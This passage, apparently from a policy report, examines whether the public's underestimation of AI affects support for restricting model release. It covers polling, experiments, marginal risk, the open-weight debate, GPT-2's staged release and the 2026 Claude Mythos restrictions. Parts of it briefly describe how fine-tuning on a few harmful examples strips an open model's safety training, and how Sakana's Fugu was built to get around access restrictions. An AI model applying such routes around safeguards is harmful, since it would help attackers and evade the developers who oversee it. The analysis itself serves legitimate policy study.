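4. Restrictions therefore come later, or are weaker, than they would if people judged the models correctly.

The first premise is doubtful for everyday work, and nobody has measured what the public believes about AI's hacking ability. Even if people underrated every dangerous ability, the conclusion would still depend on the other two premises, and there is little direct evidence for either.

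### How a low opinion of AI could affect support

Someone who thinks a new model is weak could react in more than one way when its developer offers it only to approved users. The reaction assumed in Premise 2 seems intuitive, since few people want to restrict access to a harmless tool, but others are possible.

If she thinks the model isn't dangerous, she may decide that the company is lying about its reasons, and that it calls the model dangerous to advertise it or to keep rivals out of the market. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported in September 2026 that when AI companies warn of catastrophe while spending hundreds of billions of dollars on development, critics hear "either hypocrisy or fear-based marketing". She opposes the restriction, as premise 2 predicts, but for a different reason. More warnings from the company would make her more suspicious, but a test by someone with no financial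 interest in the model might change her mind.

Or she may accept the restriction just in case, because she thinks she would lose nothing by giving up a model that can't do much. Her low opinion of AI then makes restrictions easier to introduce, which is the opposite of the effect predicted in premise 2.

A little algebra shows why reasoning alone can't settle the matter. Let b be how capable she thinks the model is, D(b) the harm she expects if everyone can use it, and V(b) the good she expects from the same access. Leaving aside her suspicions about the company, she supports a restriction when

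D(b) > V(b)

A more capable model can usually do both more harm and more good, so correcting an underestimate tends to raise both D and V. Her support for the restriction grows only if D rises by more than V. Suppose, with invented scores out of ten, that she starts at D = 2 and V = 1, so she supports the restriction. If accurate information raises her scores to D = 5 and V = 7, she will oppose it. Someone who went from D = 2 and V = 3 to D = 8 and V = 5 would switch from opposing the restriction to supporting it.

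Which of the two rises faster probably depends on what people learn. News that a model can do a family's taxes mostly raises V, while news that it can break into a bank mostly raises D, though the bank's security staff may see some value in that ability. A campaign to show the public how good AI has become could therefore increase or reduce support for restrictions, depending on its examples.

Suspicion of AI companies is common. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,690 US adults in which 43% thought the AI industry's proposals for regulating itself were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Yet 80% of respondents would let the federal government block the release of an AI system that turned out to pose a risk. Many people who distrust the companies evidently don't object to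 restrictions as such. They may object only to companies, rather than the government, deciding who gets a model.

### What surveys show about perceived capability and regulation

The obvious test of premise 2 is to ask the same people how capable they think a model is and who should be allowed to use it. No large survey seems to have published that comparison. Anthropic collected some of the data in a survey of almost 52,000 Americans, which covered both AI's ability at 14 work tasks and the government's role. But the published results connect the ability ratings only to whether people want AI in their own jobs. The better people thought AI was at a kind of work, the more willing they were to use it for that work. This is evidence that V rises with perceived capability, but it doesn't measure D.

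Researchers have studied perceived risk more often than beliefs about capability. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports an experiment from December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Participants chose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and war. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

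People chose proposals that prioritized safety 12 percentage points more often than those that prioritized innovation. The preference was stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally. On a separate question, people who saw AI as a high risk and people who knew more about AI were both more likely to say that it needed regulation.

Using American data from 2023, Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) found in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* that people who perceived more risk were more likely to support both slowing AI development and banning some advanced systems, while people who trusted AI technology were less likely to.

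These results don't clearly support premise 2, because people who see more risk in AI don't all think it is more capable. Some do, but others want it regulated because they think it works badly and that employers and police forces will rely on it anyway. The link with knowledge that Lundgren and Tallberg found is more promising as evidence for the premise, but people who know more about AI may know more about its faults as well as its abilities. Bullock and colleagues' result on trust counts slightly against the premise, because people who trust a technology probably think it works.

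Comparing users with non-users doesn't support premise 2 either. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's June–July 2026 survey, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI, compared with 71% of people who had not used it in the past month. The groups were small, so the gap could be due to chance, but it was about as large in the spring (60% against 67%). Non-users were also more likely than heavy users to say the government had done too much (13% against 6%), so they did not simply want more regulation.

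Anthropic's survey found a similar split among the 6% of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home. They were about as likely as everyone else to want the government involved in AI (74% compared with 71%), but much less likely to want AI development slowed or stopped. If heavy use raises people's opinion of what AI can do, it doesn't seem to make them want to slow its development. However, these users may have already liked new technology before they tried a chatbot.

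Opinion over time doesn't fit premise 2 well. Between 2023 and 2026, people became slightly less likely to say that AI performs worse than humans at several tasks. But the share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good ended almost where it started, going from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026.

### Experiments that tried to change people's views

Experiments, unlike surveys, can show whether changing a person's beliefs about AI would change her politics. The experiment that comes closest to testing premise 2 provides evidence against it.

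For *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024), Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia recruited 1,041 working-age British adults with ChatGPT accounts in July 2023. Everyone did three short work tasks: improving an email about a dispute at work, judging the persuasiveness of two opposing texts, and answering questions about a complicated document. The researchers encouraged 504 of them, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. Then they asked both groups the same questions about AI and politics.

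People in the ChatGPT group were 7 to 10 percentage points less likely than the control group to see AI as a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some uses of it. They were also 5 to 8 points more likely to think that AI would benefit people like them and that its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. They were more supportive of state-funded training, so they had not turned against government in general. The great majority of those who used ChatGPT rated it as useful, which means they had not dismissed it as too weak to worry about.

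Half an hour of useful work seems to have raised V and lowered D in the algebra above. The researchers did not measure how capable people thought ChatGPT was, so they can't confirm that a change in perceived capability caused the change in attitudes. The tasks were also harmless. Watching an agent take over a company's network for half an hour might well have had the opposite effect, but no public model could do that in July 2023.

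UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) summarises an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang told 2,440 US adults that AI would cause large job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or told them nothing. According to ScienceBlog, they ran it in March 2024. The nearest date caused no more concern than the most distant one. Overall, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment but had no effect on support for limiting automation, paying for retraining or a universal basic income. This suggests that people can take in a warning about AI without changing their minds about policy, although these warnings concerned future AI and jobs, and barely touched on who should have access to a model.

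Earlier experiments on automation produced mixed results. Haslberger and colleagues recount that Zhang found in 2022 that information about automation risk changed people's factual beliefs but not their policy preferences. In the same year, Gallego and her co-authors found in Spain that information about technological risks raised support for slowing technological change, but not for compensating the people it harms. Bullock and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Heinrich and Witko in which describing AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulating it, but only among people who knew more about technology.

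Wording could be another influence. Journalists and companies often write that a model "thinks" or "decides", and critics worry that such human-like language makes readers overrate AI. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about language models or recommendation systems. Half of these readers got versions with human-like wording, and half got versions without it. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Everyone answered questions before and after reading.

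The researchers summarised the evidence for each change with a Bayes factor,

BF = P(data | there is an effect) / P(data | there is no effect)

A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if the text had an effect as if it had none, and a factor below 1 favours no effect. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured human-like wording having no effect on 12 of 13 measures, including views on safety testing and on AI's impact on society. It was inconclusive on the remaining measure, how AI will compare with human teachers.

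The frightening articles made readers think worse of AI's impact on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000) and reduced their faith that testing could make AI safe (a Bayes factor of about 37). The second result is less reliable because Hou and colleagues used different questions about testing before and after the reading and did not vary their order.

The articles made people more worried about AI, but the evidence favoured no effect, by about seven to one, on an overall measure of whether they expected AI to match or replace human workers. The second result is more relevant to premise 2 because the measure, though a forecast, comes closer to perceived capability than anything else in the experiment. Hou and colleagues did not ask about policy, so it is unknown whether participants would also have supported tighter rules.

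Live events may have larger effects. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience's median estimate of the existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a talk and discussion at Harvard. The people who had known least about the subject changed their estimates the most. But there was no control group, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk and already had a median estimate of 50%. Afterwards, 96% agreed that the risk should be a global priority, but someone can agree with that without taking a view on whether a particular model should be public.

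In this work, people seem to respond more to specific dangers than to AI's general ability. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) reviews the literature and similarly concludes that support for regulation tends to rise when people learn of particular risks, such as surveillance or discrimination. A proper test of premise 2 would randomly assign people to three groups. One would see a verified demonstration of a named model hacking a network, another would see the same model doing useful office work, and the third would see nothing. All three would then say whether that model should be open to everyone, limited to approved users or available for download. The experiment would be cheap, but surprisingly, nobody seems to have run it.

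### Most Americans already want regulation

Polling is a bigger problem for the argument than the lack of experiments. According to Axios, most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer Google search. If a low opinion of AI made people relaxed about it, they should be relaxed now, but Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% of US adults said AI was moving too fast, 19% that its pace was about right and 2% that it was too slow. In a 2023 Sentience Institute survey, 49% said it was too fast, though the samples differed.

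In another survey, by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of US adults wanted to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development, and 9% preferred faster development. Even if everyone had accurate beliefs about AI capabilities, support for these rules could rise by at most 20 percentage points.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June 2026 poll in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between policies. The institute used opt-in online panels and, according to TIME, favours "a more cautious path" in AI development.

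| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Required or voluntary government review of the most capable models | 65% | 22% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards or a ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban on more powerful AI or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

Support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. A ban on AI more powerful than today's, until research proves it safe, had 63% support when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when it was mandatory standards. A campaigner could accurately quote either figure. The standards option may also have gained support because its wording mentioned preventing bioweapons and loss of human control.

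Defenders of the argument can reply that wanting regulation in general is different from wanting restrictions on particular models. When Anthropic asked where the government should act, support was highest for privacy (56%), child safety (52%) and liability for harm (49%). A law on children's data would not limit who may use a model that can hack a network. Someone could want all three because of what today's chatbots do to teenagers, without having considered whether a stronger model should be available for download.

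Polls on whether to release AI models are scarce and old. AI Policy Institute's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* found that in September 2023, 47% of voters opposed open-sourcing powerful AI models, 23% supported it, and 30% took neither side. That poll predates all of today's important open-weight models. When Verasight asked in June 2026 whether people trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the safety of a disputed model, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion, so they are unlikely to have had a firm view on who should be allowed to use the model.

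The polls also give little evidence of how much voters care. Pew found that 63% thought AI was moving too fast, but only 27% of respondents in Anthropic's survey put slowing it down among their top three ways of making AI benefit humanity. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 74% predicted that AI would become a more important political issue, which doesn't show how important it was to them.

Many people who want AI regulated also doubt the government's ability to regulate it. University of Georgia's *Pew Study Finds Americans Fear AI’s Societal Impact* reports that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in that ability. *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a poll by the free-speech group FIRE, found that 72% were at least somewhat concerned about everyday use of AI, and the same share were concerned about the government regulating it.

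So underestimating AI could still weaken support for specific restrictions, or make people care less about them, without the effect showing up in these polls. This possibility answers the objection to premise 2 but gives no reason to believe the premise.

### Whether lawmakers follow public opinion

Premise 3 holds only if lawmakers respond to what the public believes. For years, American policy on AI did not match what the public said it wanted. Lundgren and Tallberg compared their survey results with the major powers' approaches to AI and found that the American approach, which emphasizes innovation and market-led governance, fitted public preferences worst, even among Americans. They ran the survey in December 2025, the same month the president issued an order meant to override state AI laws. Six months later, in an AI Policy Institute poll, only 16% of likely voters said they would bar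 states from regulating AI, while half would let states act until Congress passed its own law.

Policy moved towards public opinion in 2026. In May, Fortune (2026) reported that Donald Trump was considering a government review of AI models before release, and presented this as a response to growing concern about AI safety and data centres. On 2 June, Trump issued an order to coordinate federal screening of some frontier models for up to 30 days before release. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* attributes the change to Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April.

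The two Annenberg surveys were conducted before and after these events, and most of the same people answered both. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65% in February and March to 68% in June and July, a change small enough to be chance. Opposition to local data centres rose from 49% to 61% over the same period, so the surveys could detect a real shift in opinion. Washington changed course on frontier models while the public's demand for regulation hardly moved. This timing fits the Stimson Center's explanation better than Fortune's, even though demand may have grown somewhat more than the figures suggest, since the government had acted by the second survey.

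Lawmakers can react very quickly to public attention, which isn't the same as public opinion. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Axios reported that the story drew 142 million views on X, and that within about a day and a half lawmakers from both parties were calling for action. Even Senator Ted Cruz, one of the loudest advocates of beating China in AI, said that guardrails were needed. Calling for a law commits a lawmaker to little, though, and these lawmakers were reacting to an insider's warning about future AI. Nothing suggests that voters had revised their estimates of what current models can do.

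Politicians may also influence what voters think. Matt Levendusky, a political scientist at the Annenberg Public Policy Center, said that people in both parties worry about AI and want to see how politicians respond. If voters take their views on particular restrictions from party leaders, correcting their beliefs about capability would do little to change their support for those restrictions until the leaders had made up their minds.

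The argument is more convincing when the mistaken beliefs belong to officials, because they can act on a test result or a briefing without waiting for voters. The June order came within two months of the Mythos announcement. Even for officials, the argument is incomplete, because nobody has traced a policy to their disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025. Restrictions by companies don't depend on public opinion in the same way. For example, no law required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview.

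## The arguments for restricted and open release

Companies can restrict their own models, so access depends on what persuades them as well as on the law. Debates about access often combine the decision to let the public use a model through an app with the decision to let anyone download its weights. A person can support public use of the app without wanting the weights released outside the company.

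### The case for restriction

The first argument for restricting release is that a model able to do a specialist's work can also do it for a criminal, so more people could carry out attacks that used to require rare skill. Anthropic published evidence that Mythos Preview had such skill. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports a test on security flaws in the Firefox browser in which Mythos Preview produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous model produced two in several hundred attempts.

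Supporters of restriction usually want to delay wider release, not ban it permanently. Under the standard plan, as Leicht describes it in *Cut Off*, the developer first gives the model to defenders, who use it to find and repair weaknesses. It then gives access to customers it trusts not to commit crimes, and perhaps to everyone else once the model is no longer the strongest. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, the White House followed similar reasoning after Mythos. Its strategy was for American companies and agencies to fix as many flaws as they could before adversaries had comparable tools.

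Months of early access help only if developers use that head start to write repairs and users install them. Mythos is very good at finding flaws, but the Stimson Center, an American think tank, points out that developers often can't keep up with the reports they already get. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3 used such repairs to build its attacks on Firefox.

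The argument for restricting release is strongest for open weights, because releasing them can't be undone, while a closed model can still be opened later. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) explain why this matters in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint report by Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.ai, the company that published GLM-5.3. Z.ai's involvement makes the report hard to dismiss as a closed rival's attack on openness.

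They write that training a model on a small number of harmful examples can undo its safety training. An attacker doesn't need to write the examples, because the model will produce them if prompted. Most criminals couldn't do this themselves, but one skilled team can remove the safeguards and post the altered model for everyone else.

Tse and colleagues therefore recommend judging an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do after further training, and setting a lower danger threshold for it than for a closed model. They concede that running and retraining the largest models takes a lot of hardware and expertise, so for now the risk comes mainly from such groups.

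Developers can reduce the danger by removing hazardous material from the training data, since nobody can reactivate an ability that the model never learned. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences, although a user can still supply the missing information. Filtering probably works better for biological weapons than for hacking, because hacking relies on many of the same skills as ordinary programming.

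### The case for openness

Defenders need strong models too, and restrictions can take those models away. The US order of 12 June 2026 barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two strongest models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that those barred included people defending the networks of America's partners. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* argued that the order had not improved safety. Its writer, who had supported earlier attempts to put AI under government oversight, objected that no rules described how, or on what evidence, officials could switch off such a model.

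Open weights allow defenders to respond to an attack without needing a provider's permission. Some research on how models work internally also requires access to the weights. A hospital can run the model on its own premises and keep its patients' data there, and speakers of a language that large companies neglect can train the model further in that language.

A June 2026 essay from the Stimson Center argues that access limits work only briefly, because other developers catch up. It also argues that the limits divert governments' and companies' money and attention from making computer systems harder to attack. The essay mentions that the Trump administration proposed cutting $700 million from the 2027 budget of the agency that protects American infrastructure from cyberattacks.

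That cut is a good reason to worry about American cyber defence, but not to blame access limits. The essay doesn't show that the administration would have spent the money on defence if Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone, and a government can restrict a model and repair its networks at the same time. The essay accepts that a temporary restriction "may have been the right choice for Mythos", but opposes making such restrictions the normal policy.

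The essay's forecast that an open model would have Mythos's risky abilities within a year has held up better. The essay cited an estimate that open models trail by six to nine months. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fulfilled the forecast in a little over four months. In *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*, Chen and LaMattina interviewed Stimson analyst Giulia Neaher, who gave China's progress with open models as a reason restricting access won't stop bad actors.

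Attackers may not have to wait for a single model to catch up. *Model Panic*, by the R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours openness, cites Fugu, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that coordinates several agents on one task. Sakana designed Fugu to get around access restrictions and reported that it matched Mythos and Fable. R Street concluded that a company can restrict access to a model but can't stop others from reproducing its abilities.

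Restricted release also concentrates power if only a few companies and agencies have the strongest models, because they decide who benefits from them. ORF Middle East, a think tank, noted that foreign institutions can't make a private American company give them the access their regulators think their financial systems need. Stimson expects some countries to respond by choosing Chinese models, which would reduce American influence. It also fears that officials could use safety rules to punish companies that displease them.

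Many people in the industry want clear rules rather than full openness or restrictions improvised case by case. Investors and executives asked for such rules in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, said "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". Siméon Campos, who founded an AI company, warned that rules need benchmarks, which the leading companies could try to game.

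### What each side assumes about capability

| Argument | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Restrict, because misuse gets easier | The model makes serious harm clearly more likely than existing tools do |
| Restrict, because defenders need time | Other developers need long enough to catch up for defenders to make repairs |
| Restrict, because nobody can recall weights | Someone could bring out a dangerous ability after release that tests missed or safeguards had blocked |
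| Open, because defenders and researchers need the model | The model is good enough to help them, and helps them at least as much as it helps attackers |
| Open, because similar models are coming | Other developers will catch up soon, whatever one company does |
| Open, because closed access concentrates power | People without the model are at a real disadvantage |

None of the arguments for openness in the table requires the model to be weak. The argument about power depends on the model being capable, since a monopoly on a weak one would give nobody much power. Only a cruder argument for release, that the danger is hype, relies on a low opinion of the model. Correcting people who underestimate AI would therefore weaken that argument and make the serious arguments for both open and restricted release stronger.

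People who agree on every test score can still disagree about access. Much of their disagreement is about how long other developers take to catch up, and whether that is long enough to fix vulnerable systems. GLM-5.3 showed hacking skill similar to Mythos Preview's about five months later. That is enough time to repair a browser that updates itself but not to replace the old equipment in a water plant, so supporters of restriction and of openness can each point to systems that fit their case.

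In June, Tanabe thought that controlled access was working. She warned that if it broke down, there would be little time to prepare for misuse, so companies should plan on the assumption that some attacks will succeed. Stimson calls for much the same preparation but is far more hostile to the controls.

### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to the risk from tools people already have. *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) called it the critical question about open models and named closed models and older technology as possible comparisons. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) developed a framework for assessing marginal risk and found that earlier studies disagreed about misuse partly because they examined different parts of the problem under different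 assumptions.

For one kind of harmful task, the simplest version is

marginal risk per attempt = p(new) − p(old)

where p(new) is the share of attempts that succeed with the new model and p(old) is the share that succeed with the best tool already available.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5% of attempts succeed without AI, 12% with a model that is already public, and 20% with a new model. Releasing the new model would then raise the success rate by 8 percentage points, or 80 more successes per 1,000 attempts. People who misjudge how much either model helps will also misjudge this increase.

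| What the person believes | Success with existing tools | Success with the new model | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 12% | 20% | 80 |
| The new model is no better than the old one | 12% | 12% | 0 |
| There is no old model | 5% | 20% | 150 |
| The old model is weaker than it is | 8% | 20% | 120 |
| Both models are weaker than they are, by the same amount | 8% | 16% | 80 |

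The error in the answer is the error about the new model minus the error about the old one. In the last row, the person underestimates both models by 4 points, so the errors cancel.

Underestimating AI can therefore make a release look safer or more dangerous than it is. Someone who underrates free chatbots but believes the headlines about a restricted model will exaggerate the danger of releasing it, as in the fourth row. The claim that public underestimation leads to weak restrictions holds only for people who underrate the new model more than they underrate the old one.

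The simple version also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If the release leads more people to try and attempts rise from 1,000 to 1,500, successes go from 120 to 300, an increase of 180. If defenders use the new model to stop 40% of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, however, 1,000 attempts produce 120 successes, the same number as before the release.

The harm a release causes also depends on how soon an equally good model would be published anyway. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts a month and another company will publish such a model in three months. The first company's release then causes 240 extra successes in those three months, and any later ones would have happened without it. The argument that similar models are coming relies on this reasoning, and it fails if the second company publishes only because the first one did.

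*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI tested it on practical biological knowledge that could help someone make a weapon. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and leading open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so publishing one more such model probably changed little. But the best models on that test were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so gpt-oss-120b would have looked much more worrying compared with a world without AI. Test scores also don't measure how often someone would succeed at making a weapon, so researchers try to measure uplift directly.

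Small increases can also add up to a large one. If five releases in a row each add 8 points, success rises from 12% to 52%, even though every release passed the same test. Tse and colleagues make this objection and recommend that developers regularly check whether the combined increase has changed what they should publish. Without such a check, each company can justify releasing its own model by pointing to its competitors' latest ones.

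Nobody knows the percentages for the worst harms. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) still lists the marginal risk of open models as an unresolved question and describes cost-benefit analysis as a poor fit for decisions with such high stakes and uncertainty. It presents an alternative from climate planning, in which analysts test each option against many possible futures and look for an option that works tolerably well in most of them. Delayed release might do well on this test because a developer can still publish the weights later, but researchers have hardly tried these methods on frontier AI.

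### Whether restriction makes people underestimate AI

Some people argue that restricting a model contributes to the public ignorance that later distorts the debate, because the public can't try the model and may not believe insiders' reports. *Elliot Callender's Shortform* argues that without access, much of the public will dismiss even whistleblowers' warnings as hype, whereas people who had used very capable agents might start to worry about their jobs or about attacks. On this view, people who want to slow AI development have a reason to want the public to have good models.

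OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes the related argument, which Altman had also made to Congress, that gradual releases help society understand AI and adapt to it. Both arguments support public access through an app, but not publishing weights, which most people would never download.

The problem is worse for models that a company uses internally and hasn't announced. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, warns that the dangers of these models are invisible to the public, policymakers and outside auditors, who meanwhile debate chatbots and deepfakes. *Model access for third parties*, a forum post from the time of the Mythos dispute, called it plausible that this would be the last generation of models to reach the public. That hasn't happened, and anyone who pays can now use models stronger than those of the spring.

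The evidence that restriction lowers people's opinion of AI is weak, and the alarm in Congress over Mythos points the other way.

Those who favour restriction have three replies, and each solves part of the problem.

AI companies can publish test results. People don't have to use a model to believe those results, just as they don't have to drive a car to believe a crash test, provided they trust the tester. Results from AISI should therefore persuade more sceptics than results from Anthropic. But a company can't safely describe a security flaw its model has found until someone has fixed it, so it may have to withhold its best evidence just when people most doubt its claims.

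Developers can let outsiders examine the model under supervision. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that auditors do this before a full release and that a neutral board choose who gets early access. Auditors would then have less reason to fear losing access after an unflattering report. That is a real concern, given that METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its summary of GPT-5.6 Sol. Supervised access would help researchers and officials a lot, but the public could still only read about the model. *The Perception Gap*, a forum post prompted by the reaction to GPT-5, calls for compulsory transparency between the leading companies and governments, which has the same limit.

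Developers can also delay a model's release. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3. Security partners tested the model first, then the company widened access, and it published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. A delay like this leaves the public's view of AI capabilities out of date by the same length of time.

A rough calculation suggests that a short delay in release matters less than how often people try new models. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 24 points higher in November 2026 than GPT-5, which was released 15 months earlier, a gain of about 1.6 points a month. A three-month delay therefore puts the public about 5 points behind. Someone who last tried AI when GPT-5 came out is 24 points behind, even without any restriction on access. The calculation applies only to models that companies eventually release, so it does not address IAPS's concern about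 internal models.

### GPT-2's staged release

People on both sides cite GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 but at first refused to release in full. It had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by today's standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) says that the model usually needed a few tries to produce a good passage. On familiar subjects, about half of its passages were reasonable, but it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

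OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce spam and fake posts, so it published a much smaller version and called the decision an experiment. It knew some researchers could reproduce the full model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to allow time for discussion.

Many researchers disliked OpenAI's decision to withhold the model, and some suspected a publicity stunt. The digital-rights group EFF said OpenAI had handled the release badly, whether or not it was right to withhold the model, and warned that hinting at dangers without evidence could do harm. The online magazine The Gradient published *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. It also published a defence of the company. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could last only if researchers considered how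 people might misuse what they released.

In May 2019, OpenAI adopted what it called staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It gave partners who worked on AI and security early access to the two largest versions. OpenAI released the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

OpenAI's *GPT-2*, the post that accompanied the full model, reported that researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could train GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI built a program that detected about 95% of the full model's text, but thought this rate too low to rely on the program alone. The company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat.

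OpenAI also judged marginal risk, though it did not use the term. Its partners at Cornell University had people rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of ten.

| Version of GPT-2 | Credibility score | Gain over the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 355 million parameters | 6.07 | – |
| 774 million | 6.72 | 0.65 |
| 1.5 billion (full model) | 6.91 | 0.19 |

OpenAI became more inclined to take the last step because it added so little. The two steps together added 0.84, a small example of the compounding problem, although they seem to have caused no harm.

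The absence of misuse doesn't prove that OpenAI's caution was needless, since withholding the model would itself have limited misuse. But *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a 2019 news summary, reports that OpenAI knew of five groups that had replicated the full model, and that two Brown University graduate students with no background in language modelling had also done so by August. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, said at the time that staged release was of little use for work so easy to copy, though it might set a useful precedent.

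Supporters of openness can now cite Jack Clark, who took part in the GPT-2 release as OpenAI's policy director and later co-founded Anthropic. He wrote in *GPT-2 five years later* (2024) that every misuse OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly much later, with much better models, and so far with less serious effects than expected. He thought that holding GPT-2 back had encouraged people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong. He also estimated that the cost of training such a model had fallen from about $100,000 to $500 in five years, and concluded that nobody can control a technology that gets cheaper so fast.

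That last point counts against long restrictions more than short ones. A steady 200-fold fall over five years is a fall of only about 41% every six months, so a company could still give defenders half a year.

In early 2025, OpenAI described its treatment of GPT-2 as "outsized caution" that made sense only if AI would advance in one sudden leap. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that nobody had based the decision on a sudden leap and that many security experts had thanked the company, according to *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He was troubled that OpenAI seemed to be concluding that companies should keep releasing models until someone has overwhelming evidence of imminent danger.

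The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that when a technology improves exponentially, people who wait for visible harm will act too late, so some precautions will look silly afterwards. He is right that one unnecessary precaution doesn't discredit the next. But a company could use the same reasoning to defend withholding any model, so it still needs evidence about the particular model.

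In 2026, GPT-2 became the standard comparison for Mythos. The Decoder thought the difference was that Anthropic had concrete findings, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. In 2019, OpenAI had impressive text samples and a list of feared misuses. Clark admitted that OpenAI had tested too few of the misuses it warned about, though it had at least compared GPT-2's news articles with real ones. Simon Willison remarked that calling a model too dangerous to release is a great way to create buzz, but he expected the caution was justified this time.

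Clark's review made him wary of licences for AI developers and of rules that would make open models harder to release. He still supported one proposal from the original announcement, that governments should measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

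## The 2026 restrictions on Claude Mythos and Claude Fable

Since June 2026, Anthropic has offered its strongest AI under two names. Claude Mythos is for organisations it has approved, and Claude Fable is the same model for everyone else, with safeguards around its most dangerous abilities. Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos in April, and both went offline in June under a government order.

| Date in 2026 | Claude Mythos | Claude Fable |
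|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview opens to 11 partners and more than 40 other organisations | Not yet released |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 opens to the organisations that had Mythos Preview | Fable 5 opens to everyone |
| 12 June | Offline for everyone | Offline for everyone |
| 26 June | The US government approves its return to some US organisations | Still offline |
| 1 July | Approved organisations only | Back worldwide |
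| 9 November | Mythos 5.2, for vetted organisations that apply | Fable 5.2, open to everyone |

### Mythos Preview

Anthropic explained the first restriction in its 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The company wrote that Mythos Preview was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, nearly all of them without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many products use to process video. Automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without catching the flaw.

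Anthropic described in detail only flaws that developers had already fixed. For many others, it published only a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from the text of a report. Changing one word of the report changes the hash, so when Anthropic publishes the report, anyone can confirm that the company already had it in April. This partly helps when evidence is too dangerous to publish, but until the report appears, outsiders can't tell whether the flaw is serious.

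The partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free use. The company did not plan to release Mythos Preview to everyone. It hoped to offer equally capable models to the public once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output, and planned to try those safeguards first on a weaker model.

### What the UK's testers measured

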